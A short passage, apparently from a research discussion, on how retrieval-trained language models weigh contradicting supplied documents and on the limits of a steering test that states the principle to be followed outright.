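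Supplied documents raise the same problem. ProbeRAG trains the model to attend to statements that contradict what it had learned, which is useful if they come from an updated manual but makes the model more likely to repeat an error it could have corrected if they come from an unreliable web page. A separate input for guidance avoids part of this problem, because the developer can strengthen the guidance without giving every text in the prompt more influence.

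Dierking and colleagues note that a deployed model usually has to work out for itself which principle applies to a user and weigh it against others. Their steering test states the principle outright, so a model that passes has shown only that it can follow a principle it is given, which is the simpler part of the task.
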